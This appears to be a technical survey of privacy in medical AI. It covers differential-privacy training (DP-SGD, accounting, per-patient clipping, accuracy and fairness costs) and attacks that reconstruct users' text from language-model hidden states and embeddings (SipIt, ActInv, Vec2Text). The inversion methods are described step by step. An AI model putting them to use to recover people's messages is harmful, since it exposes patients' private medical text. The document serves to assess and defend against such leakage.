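Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The computer takes a small batch of records and calculates how the model's error would change if each of its learned numbers, or weights, rose slightly. This list of rates of change is the gradient, and the computer moves the weights against it to reduce the error. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise:

1. Choose a batch at random, with B records on average.
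2. Calculate a separate gradient g_i for each record in the batch.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C, the clipping norm: g̃_i = g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the total. Here σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide the total by B, multiply it by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the weights.
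6. Update the running total of the privacy budget and start again.

For example, a model with two weights might have the gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0), (−0.3, 0.4) and (0, −0.8) for a batch of four patients. The first has length 5, so with C = 1, clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the others unchanged. The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.4). With σ = 1, the noise might be (0.5, −1.1), which makes the total (1.4, −0.7) and the average (0.35, −0.175). At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by −0.035 and +0.0175, so the noise has reversed the direction of the second weight's change. In a batch of 1,000, noise of the same size would typically change the average by only 0.001.

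Adding or removing one record changes the total by at most C, however unusual the patient is. That is the sensitivity, and σ is the noise as a multiple of it. (In the formulas that Mohammadi and colleagues give, the noise comes after the averaging but at full size. Anyone who copies them literally will add B times too much.)

### Adding up thousands of steps

Training takes thousands of steps, and each uses some of the privacy budget. Software called a privacy accountant works out the total. Many accountants use the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

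D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1)

P and Q are the distributions of the result with and without one record, and α is a number above 1. For a step that includes the record, the divergence is at most α/(2σ²). Divergences add up across steps, and the accountant converts the total R into ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), using the α that gives the smallest ε.

Random batches reduce the total considerably, because a patient takes part in only some of the steps and an attacker doesn't know which. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, proved a simple bound for training in which each record joins one randomly chosen step in every pass through the data. If an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the training data, no membership inference attack on the finished model can be right more often than

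1/2 + 1/4 · √((1 + (e^{1/σ²} − 1)/M)^E − 1)

where M is the number of steps in each pass and E is the number of passes. The table applies this to 8,000 patients with one record each and 20 passes.

| Batch size | Noise multiplier σ | Steps | Noise in the average gradient | Attack accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0125 C | 66% |
| 80 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.025 C | 56% |
| 800 | 2 | 200 | 0.0025 C | 72% |
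| 800 | 4 | 200 | 0.005 C | 59% |

The privacy accountant's assumptions have to match the training code. Ertan and van Dijk point out that most analyses assume each record joins each batch independently, while ordinary training loops use every record once per pass.

### Choosing the settings

At the same σ, a larger batch gives weaker privacy, because each patient takes part in a larger share of the steps. But it also dilutes the noise, which leaves room to raise σ. In the table, a batch of 800 with σ = 4 has less noise and a lower attack limit than a batch of 80 with σ = 1. However, the model gets only 200 updates instead of 2,000, and making up the difference takes ten times the computation and uses more of the privacy budget.

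Setting the clipping norm C too low distorts most of the gradients, but the noise grows with C, so setting it too high adds noise for no benefit. Developers usually find a good value by trial and error, and each trial on the same patients' records uses some of the privacy budget.

Larger models get more total noise because each weight gets its own. Across n weights, the noise has a total length of about σC√n, which is 148σC for the heart monitor's 22,000 weights and about 7,000σC for an image model with 49.5 million. The gradients from a batch of B records add up to at most BC, so large models need large batches or fewer trainable weights. The model also can't use batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each record using the others in its batch, because it makes one patient's gradient depend on other patients.

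Pre-training makes the largest difference. A model that has already learned from other data has less to learn from the noisy gradients, and pre-training on public data uses no privacy budget. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to detect five findings on chest X-rays. They trained the same model from five starting points, using 591,884 X-rays from five datasets.

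| Starting point | Average AUC without privacy | Average AUC at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Ordinary photographs, with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Ordinary photographs, without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels and DP-SGD | 0.844 | 0.772 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model learned almost nothing when it started from random weights. Starting from weights pre-trained on X-rays worked best, but those X-rays also came from patients, who are protected only if the pre-training is private too. The pre-training in the last row was private, with ε = 7.93.

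The X-ray models had already learned the same five findings in pre-training, so they needed to learn little from the private data. In seven of the 100 private runs, the best version was the one after the first pass, and all seven had started from X-ray models. This partly explains why private training reduced their performance so little. A hospital training a model for a new task would probably see a larger drop.

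The same study tried low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Combined with X-ray pre-training at ε ≤ 1, it cut the loss of AUC by about half on both datasets tested.

### Patients with many records

DP-SGD protects the unit whose gradient is clipped, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) explains. If that unit is one ECG, a patient with 20 ECGs can change the summed gradient by up to 20C, where C is the clipping norm, instead of C. Suppose every record is used in every step and the noise gives ε = 1 for one ECG, at δ = 10⁻⁵. By Balle and Wang's condition, **the guarantee is then ε ≈ 6 for a patient with five ECGs and ε ≈ 36 for one with 20**. These are worst cases, in which all of a patient's gradients point the same way. ECGs from one heart tend to look alike, so their gradients may well point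 in similar directions.

In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on real ECGs, each using the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each patient, they compared predictions on later records from the 100 or so models trained on that patient's earlier records with predictions from the other models. Training on a patient's earlier records changed the predicted probability of a condition by more than 70 percentage points in some cases. With record-level differential privacy, the changes were still significant in a substantial share of records at ε = 1, the strictest setting they used.

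With patient-level privacy, the changes almost disappeared. In one of the two ECG datasets, Knolle and colleagues found no affected later records at ε of 1, 10 or 100, and two at ε = 1,000. In the other, they found none at any setting. They implemented patient-level privacy by keeping only each patient's latest training record, which probably explains much of the improvement, since ε = 1,000 provides practically no privacy guarantee. Discarding the other records also lowered accuracy, so they think they overestimated how much accuracy is lost to patient-level privacy.

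A developer can keep all the records by clipping each patient's whole contribution. The computer combines the gradients from all of a patient's recordings, clips the result to a length of at most C, and then adds it to the other patients' gradients. The same limit therefore applies to someone with 200 recordings as to someone with one. Because the noise has to hide a patient's whole contribution, its effect on the average depends on the number of patients, and 100,000 recordings from 1,000 people provide only 1,000 contributions to average over.

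Many medical studies still use the weaker unit of privacy, the single training example. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which trains a medical dialogue model, does so by default, but acknowledges that health care may need protection for all of a patient's data together.

### Recurrent models

A recurrent model reuses its weights at every time step, so the gradient for a recording is a sum over all its steps. Clipping that sum once limits a patient's influence regardless of the recording's length. If the developer cuts the recording into one-minute windows and clips each separately, a patient who wore the watch for a week contributes 10,080 clipped gradients instead of one.

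*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) showed that whole-person clipping could work for models that predict the next word someone will type. In each round, the system gave a copy of the model to each user in a random sample, trained each copy on that user's text, and clipped the difference between the trained copy and the original. It then averaged the clipped differences and added noise.

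With 763,430 users, the private model predicted 17.5% of words correctly, the same as the ordinary model, at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Matching the ordinary model required about 5,000 users per training round instead of 100, which took roughly 60 times the computation. The same training with 100 million users would have given ε = 1.2. Adding more noise reduced accuracy to 16.3% at ε = 2.0.

Recurrent models may also leak more to begin with than feed-forward networks, which carry no memory from step to step. In *On the Privacy Risks of Deploying Recurrent Neural Networks in Machine Learning*, Yang, Gohari and Topcu (2023) compared the two types, matched for size, on image classification, French-to-English translation and finding the way through a maze of rooms. Membership inference was consistently more accurate against the recurrent models, although the gap narrowed with longer training.

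The recurrent models were more confident on their training data than the feed-forward models and retained information about it for longer. In the maze task, the recurrent model needed about 20 steps in a maze it had trained on and 35 in a new one, while the feed-forward model needed 35 in both. When Yang and colleagues supplied the training data in batches, attacks on the feed-forward models soon did no better than guessing for the older batches, but attacks on the recurrent models still worked. At the same noise level, DP-SGD also reduced the recurrent models' performance more.

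None of these tasks used medical data, and the recurrent and feed-forward models differed in more than recurrence. For images, the feed-forward model was a stack of 101 filtering layers, while the recurrent model processed the image as a sequence. The result is a good reason to test a recurrent heart monitor for membership inference, but it doesn't show that a feed-forward monitor would be safer.

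### The accuracy cost in medical studies

Mohammadi and colleagues collected results from studies that compared private and ordinary models. The table gives a selection.

| Data | Without privacy | Strict privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.897 | 0.840 at ε = 0.5 | 0.874 at ε = 7.9 |
| Abdominal CT scans (AUC) | 0.997 | 0.92 at ε = 0.5 | 0.993 at ε = 8 |
| Skin photographs (accuracy) | 69.1% | 43% at ε = 3 | 61.2% at ε = 10 |
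| Synthetic health records (AUC) | 0.800 | 0.661 at ε = 1 | 0.678 at ε = 10 |
| Intensive-care time series (accuracy) | 88.5% | 75.3% at ε = 2 | 78.2% at ε = 10 |
| Speech disorders (accuracy) | 99.1% | 88.3% at ε = 0.9 | 95.3% at ε = 7.5 |
| Brain waves and motion sensors (accuracy) | 99.3% | 98.7% at ε = 1 | not reported |

The rows in the table differ in task, dataset size and sometimes method, so they can't show that one kind of data is inherently harder to protect. Still, pre-trained models trained on large imaging datasets generally lost little performance at looser privacy settings, while models trained on skin photographs, health records and intensive-care data lost more. Many of the studies omit δ or the accounting method, which makes their ε values hard to interpret.

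*Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (Sana, 2026) studies a task closer to the watch's. Sana trained a partly recurrent network on motion data from three groups of volunteers. Falls are rare, so Sana's variant of DP-SGD adds less noise to batches that contain more of them. The table gives the ε that Sana states and the F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed falls and false alarms.

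| Dataset | Volunteers | F1, no privacy | F1, uniform noise | F1, less noise for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SisFall | 38 | 0.933 | 0.837 (ε = 66) | 0.870 (ε = 35) |
| UP-Fall | 17 | 0.808 | 0.735 (ε = 53) | 0.820 (ε = 27) |
| MobiAct | 57 | 0.861 | 0.756 (ε = 12) | 0.831 (ε = 12) |

Even these high values of ε are probably far too low. Sana's method clips the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient. *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on hardware for private training, gives the sensitivity in that case as twice the clipping norm, which is 4 here. The method then adds noise of only 0.02 to 0.05, so by Balle and Wang's condition a single step can have an ε in the thousands. The privacy guarantee also applies to a short window of movement, not to all of a volunteer's data.

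The F1 scores therefore show how a fall detector performs with very light noise, but not how it would perform with enough noise for a useful privacy guarantee. When Sana raised the noise to 0.15 on UP-Fall, F1 fell to 0.02 or less. Because UP-Fall has only 17 volunteers, hiding any one of them would take so much noise that the model could hardly learn anything.

### Who loses most

DP-SGD tends to limit what a model learns from unusual records. Patients from a small group often have large gradients because the model fits them badly, so clipping shrinks their gradients more. The group's combined gradient is also small relative to the noise because it has few patients. If a group makes up 1% of a batch of 800, its eight clipped gradients add up to at most 8C, while the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 4C at σ = 4.

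In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar and colleagues used differential privacy to train models that classify X-rays and predict deaths in hospital. They found that large demographic groups disproportionately influenced the predictions.

Later imaging work found smaller and less regular differences. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured AUC by sex and in three age bands. With X-ray pre-training, moving to ε ≤ 1 lowered AUC by 0.051 on average and by 0.059 in the worst-performing group, usually patients aged 70 or over. The gap between the best and worst age bands widened only from 0.039 to 0.044. With pre-training on unlabelled photographs, AUC fell by 0.125 on average and by 0.156 in the worst-performing group. X-ray pre-training helped the worst-performing group more than average, but broad age bands can hide effects on people with a rare disease.

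Mohammadi and colleagues' review lists only five of its 74 studies as examining fairness under differential privacy. One of the five found that, in a model of speech disorders, privacy harmed some age groups more than others.

Training without differential privacy may not be better for small groups. Knolle and colleagues cite their earlier work, published in *Nature* in 2026, which found that patients from underrepresented groups bear a disproportionate share of the membership inference risk. So the patients who lose the most accuracy under DP-SGD may also be the ones who most need its protection.

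### Federated learning and personal models

With federated learning, the manufacturer would not have to collect recordings, but the updates that the watches send back can leak them. The updates are computed from gradients, and in the simplest case, dividing one gradient by another recovers the input.

When a layer computes z = Wx + b from a single input x, an attacker who intercepts its gradients can recover x exactly. The gradient for b is some number d, and the gradient for W is d times x, so dividing the second by the first gives x. If the gradients are 0.5 for b and (0.4, 0.15) for W, the input was (0.8, 0.3). A longer recording or a larger batch mixes many such products together, so attackers start from a made-up input and adjust it until its gradient matches the one they intercepted. In studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, DP-SGD made these reconstructions much less accurate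 but didn't eliminate the leakage.

An attacker may be able to infer sensitive facts about patients without reconstructing their records. Shen, Francisco and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Privacy and Utility in Mobile Health*, simulated federated learning with Fitbit data and daily mood scores from 4,274 medical interns. The simulated attacker tried to identify interns whose average mood was below the overall average. With federated learning alone, the attack reached an AUC above 0.90 in the worst case. The strongest differential privacy tested cut this to about 0.59, but it also lowered R², the share of variation in mood that the model explained, by 10 percentage points and made training take 43% longer.

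Noise can go in at three points:

- The server adds it after averaging the updates. This needs the least noise, but the server sees every update as it arrives.
- Each watch adds enough noise to protect its own update. This is local differential privacy, and the noise is enormous. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise across the heart monitor's 22,000 weights is about 1,100 times as long as the largest update that clipping allows. It would take about 1.2 million watches to average it down to the length of one such update.
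- Each watch adds a small share of the noise and masks its update so that the server can read only the total. With 5,000 watches, each adds about 1/71 of the standard deviation that the total needs. The protection fails if the mask does, and it weakens if many watches drop out or collude.

In a federation of hospitals, the protected unit may be a whole hospital. Noise that hides a whole hospital's data also hides each of its patients at the same ε, because changing one patient's record is one way of changing the hospital's data. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026), a study of heart-disease data, describes its guarantee as hospital-level and says that protecting each patient's record would require DP-SGD inside each hospital, but its guarantee already covers each patient. A small ε requires a lot of noise at the hospital level because there are few hospitals to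 average over. DP-SGD inside each hospital can use less noise because it has to hide only one patient.

Personalisation is simpler if nothing leaves the watch. The manufacturer can ship a model trained with differential privacy and let each watch adjust it to its wearer. The watch can do this without adding noise as long as the adjusted weights stay on it. But those weights contain information about the wearer's heart, so they need to be encrypted and kept out of backups and crash logs, like the saved state. Uploading them to improve the shared model brings back all the problems of federated learning.

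### Whether the cost is acceptable

Many clinicians would object that patients shouldn't get worse diagnoses to keep other patients' old records private. The loss of accuracy can be substantial even in favourable conditions. With X-ray pre-training at ε ≤ 1, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' model missed 22.1% of findings instead of 19.0%, and raised false alarms on 27.9% of X-rays without the finding instead of 21.9%. Their guarantee also covers only a single X-ray, so protecting all of a patient's X-rays would probably reduce accuracy further.

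The loss of accuracy can shrink as more people contribute data. McMahan and colleagues trained a model with differential privacy on data from 763,430 users and lost no accuracy. A watch manufacturer might have that many users, but a hospital studying a rare disease will never have that many patients. Pre-training helps smaller projects if suitable public data exists or the pre-training is also private.

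Comparisons on new patients also don't measure one drawback of ordinary training. Knolle and colleagues found that models trained without differential privacy were more likely to miss a new condition in patients whose records from an earlier, healthier time were in the training data. The number of missed diagnoses in their simulation was modest, but a hospital that trains a model on its own patients will see many of those patients again.

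The remaining option is a looser ε. Researchers don't agree on what counts as loose. Mohammadi and colleagues call an ε of 5 to 10 strong, while *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) calls 2 strong and 6 relaxed. Real attacks also fall short of the theoretical worst case by varying amounts. Ertan and van Dijk's attacks on an image network did little better than guessing, but on a simple linear model the best attack almost reached the worst case.

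If a project can't achieve both a small ε and a guarantee for each patient, it should usually keep the per-patient guarantee and accept a larger ε. For someone with 20 ECGs, ε = 8 for each patient is a much stronger guarantee than ε = 1 for each ECG, which allows a worst-case ε of about 36 across all 20.

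## What can be recovered from a language model's hidden states

Training with differential privacy does not protect what a patient types into the finished model. Suppose she types a question about her symptoms into a phone app that runs the first few layers of a language model and sends the hidden states to a server. The server's operator never receives her words, but the phone computed the hidden states from them, so the hidden states may reveal them. Text makes it easy to measure how much hidden states reveal, because each recovered token is either right or wrong.

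How much an attacker can recover depends mainly on whether they see a hidden state for every token or one vector for the whole text, and whether they have the model's weights.

| What the attacker sees | Where it comes from | Who may have the weights | Who may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state per token | Split inference | The server's operator | An outside auditor who checks the states for signs of unsafe answers |
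| Cached attention states | The server's working memory of a conversation | The cloud company that runs the model | An intruder who copies the memory |
| One vector for the whole text | A search index of stored embeddings | The company that built the embedding model | The company that hosts the index |
| Output probabilities | A service that returns them with its replies | The model's owner | A customer |

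### Why deep states seemed safe

Researchers used to think nobody could turn a model's internal states back into text, especially states from deep layers, as Dong, Meng and colleagues recount in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025). Most chatbots are transformers, in which each layer updates a hidden state for every token, partly by using attention to mix in information from earlier tokens. Some steps within a layer do lose information on their own. Normalisation, for example, rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) come out practically identical. Deep layers also seemed to represent meaning more than wording.

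Early attacks supported this view. When Dong and colleagues ran one on the second layer of a 32-layer Llama 2 model, it recovered none of the tokens.

A hidden state can hold far more information than is needed to identify a token. In Llama 3 8B, a token is one of about 128,000 possibilities, which takes 17 bits to record. Each token's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at two bytes per number. The layers could therefore compute many abstract features and still keep the original token.

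### Different prompts give different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers almost always keep it. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For a model with weights θ, let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s. Then, with probability 1,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

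The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual kind for chatbots, in which each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones. The vocabulary and maximum prompt length must be finite. The model's components must be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly near any point. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with learning rates between 0 and 1.

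The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their final states, treated as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that copy that token's embedding into the final state will make the states differ. Otherwise, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the end.

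Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues show that training keeps this probability at zero, because a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but can't collapse it onto a set with no volume. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

Someone could still build a model that gives different inputs the same hidden states, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also doesn't cover recurrent models or models that process images or signals.

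To check the theorem in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They found no collisions in six language models, counting two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, although people had expected later layers to bring prompts closer together.

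They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they compared about 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions.

### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Injectivity shows only that the hidden states uniquely determine the input text. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that an attacker can use to recover the text from the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in one layer.

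Suppose the patient types "my chest hurts", and each word is one token. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model until "my" produces the observed state. The second state depends only on "my" and the next token. The attacker tries "my" followed by each candidate until "my chest" matches, then finds "hurts" the same way.

This makes the search manageable. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt could be any of 50,257²⁰ sequences. SipIt needs at most about a million attempts (20 × 50,257), and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

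SipIt recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Some of the prompts were made of random tokens. Trying candidate tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to four bits. Each prompt took about two minutes for Mistral and nine for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. Using hidden states from a deeper layer took only slightly longer.

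Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that storing or transmitting hidden states amounts to handling the user's verbatim text, and that the same data-protection duties should apply. This seems right when the hidden states for every token are included.

### What injectivity doesn't guarantee

An injective function can still be practically impossible to reverse. Encryption with a fixed key, for example, turns different messages into different outputs, but nobody can recover the messages without the key. SipIt works because the attacker has the weights and can check one token at a time. With only the last token's state, the attacker would have to guess the whole prompt correctly before anything matched. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from that state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

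The theorem also doesn't say how far apart two states are. If someone adds noise to the states, SipIt is guaranteed to work only if

‖noise at position t‖ < Δ_t/2

where Δ_t is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position. Larger noise can make a wrong token look like the best match. That doesn't make the prompt safe, since an attacker can also use knowledge of which words are likely to follow each other, but the injectivity theorem no longer settles the matter.

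Rounding can give two different prompts the same hidden state. At two bytes per number, one Llama 3 8B state can take at most 2^65,536 values. Possible prompts outnumber those values once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a final state. This limit offers a patient little protection, because real messages are usually much shorter than that and far more predictable than random tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights rounded to four or eight bits, but they didn't test rounding the hidden states before sending them.

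### Recovering messages between patients and doctors

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, attacked split inference with medical text. They assumed an honest-but-curious server with all of the model's weights, including the layers on the device. Their attack, ActInv, recovers all the tokens together:

1. Start with a random token embedding at each position.
2. Run these embeddings through the device's layers and compare the result with the hidden states that the server received.
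3. Use the gradient to adjust the embeddings so that the two sets of states become more alike, and repeat up to 2,000 times.
4. Replace each adjusted embedding with the token whose embedding is nearest.

The attacker looks for the embeddings E that minimise the distance between F(E) and A, where F is the part of the model on the device and A is the set of states the server received. The attacker searches over embeddings because they are lists of numbers that can be adjusted slightly using gradients, while tokens are discrete. The attacker has to choose tokens only at the end.

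Fan and colleagues tested ActInv on iCliniq, a set of 7,321 patient-doctor dialogues averaging about 112 tokens each. The device ran the first five blocks of the model, each made up of one attention step and the processing that follows it. They measured precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, and recall, the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered.

For six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights, precision was between 99.7% and almost 100%, and recall was at least 98.4%. The Falcon3 models leaked slightly less. For the smallest, with 1 billion weights, precision was 96.8% and recall was 92.1%, while both were above 99% for the largest, with 10 billion. At 92.1% recall, about nine of the 112 tokens in a typical message are not recovered, which would rarely hide what the patient was asking about.

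Fan and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a 100-token query takes 20 to 40 seconds on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That looks about ten times too low. They measured 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 rounds of adjustment, so 1,000 to 2,000 rounds would take 200 to 400 seconds for a query of that length. In a separate test on an 8-billion-weight model, ActInv took 7.2 minutes per prompt. Even at 400 seconds per query, one card could reconstruct about 200 queries a day.

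Another experiment compared ActInv with other attacks on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, using general questions that averaged 36 tokens. The score is the average of precision and recall.

| Attack | Score | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to predict each token from its state | 43.1% | 0.2, after training |
| Dong and colleagues' attack for deep layers | 88.3% | 7.4 |
| Embedding search guided by a second language model | 98.5% | 9.6 |
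| ActInv | 99.5% | 7.2 |
| SipIt, prompts cut to a tenth of their length | 99.7% | 4.9 |
| ActInv, prompts cut to a tenth of their length | 99.7% | 0.8 |

SipIt is as accurate as ActInv but slower, because it starts a new search for each token and processes a longer prompt each time. Fan and colleagues estimate that doubling the length of a message makes SipIt take eight times as long and ActInv four times as long.

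The spread of scores matters when judging a split-inference product. Cunningham's own attack recovered only 35% to 59% of tokens, which could look like partial protection. ActInv's near-perfect scores, though on different models and texts, suggest that much of this apparent protection came from a weak attack.

### Whether more layers on the device help

Running more blocks on the device makes ActInv less accurate. Fan and colleagues measured this on the smallest Qwen3 model after setting half the numbers in the hidden states to zero, because the attack was otherwise too accurate to show much difference.

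| Blocks on the device | Precision, iCliniq | Recall, iCliniq |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| 7 | 86.8% | 75.8% |

Later blocks appear to discard information and also make the search harder. For undamaged states, the injectivity theorem rules out the complete loss of any part of the prompt, so the main obstacle is probably the difficulty of the search, which a better search method can reduce.

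Dong and colleagues designed a search for the input embeddings that produced a given hidden state. In a deep layer, a tiny change in the input can change the state enormously. At layer 8 of their Llama 2 model, the gradients for a direct search over embeddings reached about a trillion, so the search jumped around and settled on wrong answers. Their alternative builds embeddings from basis vectors. An embedding in Llama 3 is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a suitable set of 4,096 basis vectors can build any embedding in the vocabulary. The attacker searches for how much of each basis vector to use and keeps these amounts within fixed limits, which stabilises the gradients.

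The table gives results for 479 short prompts. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with 100 as the best.

| Layer of Llama 2 (out of 32) | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (direct search) | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

F1 was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. Dong and colleagues aren't sure why, but the search at layer 16 stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while the search at layer 24 kept improving until 30,000. So a product designer can't assume that each extra layer on the phone adds protection.

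With more careful settings, the attack also worked on long medical messages. Using the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, it reached an F1 of 97.9 on the 25 longest messages in a mental-health dataset and 96.7 on the 25 longest in a set of symptom descriptions. It recovered one message of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.9. It recovered none of these messages perfectly, but many of its mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, F1 was 88.3 for the mental-health messages, and the attack needed seven times as much time and ten times as much memory as on the 8-billion-weight model.

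In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied which tokens an attacker gets wrong, using the last layer of GPT-2 Small and ten-token prompts from web pages. Their attack recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it ran for longer and checked more candidate tokens at each position. SipIt recovered all of the prompts on which they compared the two methods, and was at least 27 times as fast.

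Most errors were in very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. The attack almost always got names, technical terms and digits right. If the same holds for medical text, a reconstruction with 92% of its tokens correct could still contain the drug, the dose and the diagnosis.

The attacker can also check whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. The total mismatch was about ten billion times as large for failed reconstructions as for exact ones. An attacker could therefore pick out the reliable reconstructions from thousands of stolen records.

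### Attackers without the weights

An outside auditor might receive a model's hidden states but not its weights. However, many private models are modified public models, and Dong and colleagues could almost always tell from the hidden states which public family a model came from.

The researchers then attacked a medical version of Llama 3 using only the public version's weights. On mental-health messages, the attack reached an F1 of 32, which rose to 43 after they trained the public model to imitate the medical model's hidden states. Llama 3.1, which has had more extensive further training, was harder to attack, with an F1 of 31 after the same imitation training.

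Training a separate model to translate hidden states into text worked much better. To get training data, the attacker only needs to run their own texts through the target model and collect the hidden states. The trained model recovered 61% of short instructions exactly, with an F1 score of 96.9, when they averaged 26 tokens and were similar to its training data. On a different set of texts, averaging 177 tokens, it recovered none exactly and F1 fell to 72.9.

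On the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the best F1 was 90.8 for the long mental-health messages but 60.4 for programming questions. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, which resembled the mental-health messages more than the programming questions. This kind of attack also errs differently, leaving whole sentences out of fluent text instead of inserting stray tokens. Keeping the weights secret makes attacks harder, but it is a weak defence if an attacker can use the app to produce training examples.

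### One vector for a whole text

A hospital that stores embeddings of clinical notes for search keeps one vector per note instead of one hidden state per token. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that an attacker who can query the embedding model can often recover a text from its embedding, even without the model's weights.

Vec2Text starts with a model trained to guess a text from its embedding. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A second trained model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, the method recovered 41% of the texts exactly, and keeping several candidate texts at each round raised this to 92%.

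Short texts are much easier to recover exactly than longer ones. With an OpenAI embedding model, Vec2Text recovered 61% of texts exactly when they averaged about 32 tokens, but only 8% when they averaged about 81.

Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They used a version in which invented names replaced those removed for privacy, and cut each note to 32 tokens. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names and reproduced 26% of the shortened notes exactly.

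Vec2Text did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic", whereas Słowikowski and Majewski found that rarer words were easier to recover. An attacker who has the model's weights and a hidden state for every token can check each token directly, and an unusual word stands out. Vec2Text was trained on Wikipedia and had to reconstruct unfamiliar medical terms from a single summary of the note.

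*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiment and got similar results. After one round of correction on the Wikipedia passages, token F1 was 79, compared with 80 in the original.

Newer embedding models are still vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to two commercial models and tested it on 800 health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters. Even with at most five rounds of correction and only one candidate text kept, the attack recovered 47.4% of the instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed. It recovered 14.8% from GTR-base, the model that Morris and colleagues had used for Wikipedia and the clinical notes. The instructions weren't clinical notes, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" probably made them easier to guess. On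 general instructions, the rate for the OpenAI model was 24.5%.

An ordinary language model's hidden state at one position can also summarize a prompt. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack in which a trained decoder reconstructs the meaning of a prompt from a single state of 2,048 numbers. The attacker can estimate that state from physical measurements while the model runs, so the device doesn't have to send it.

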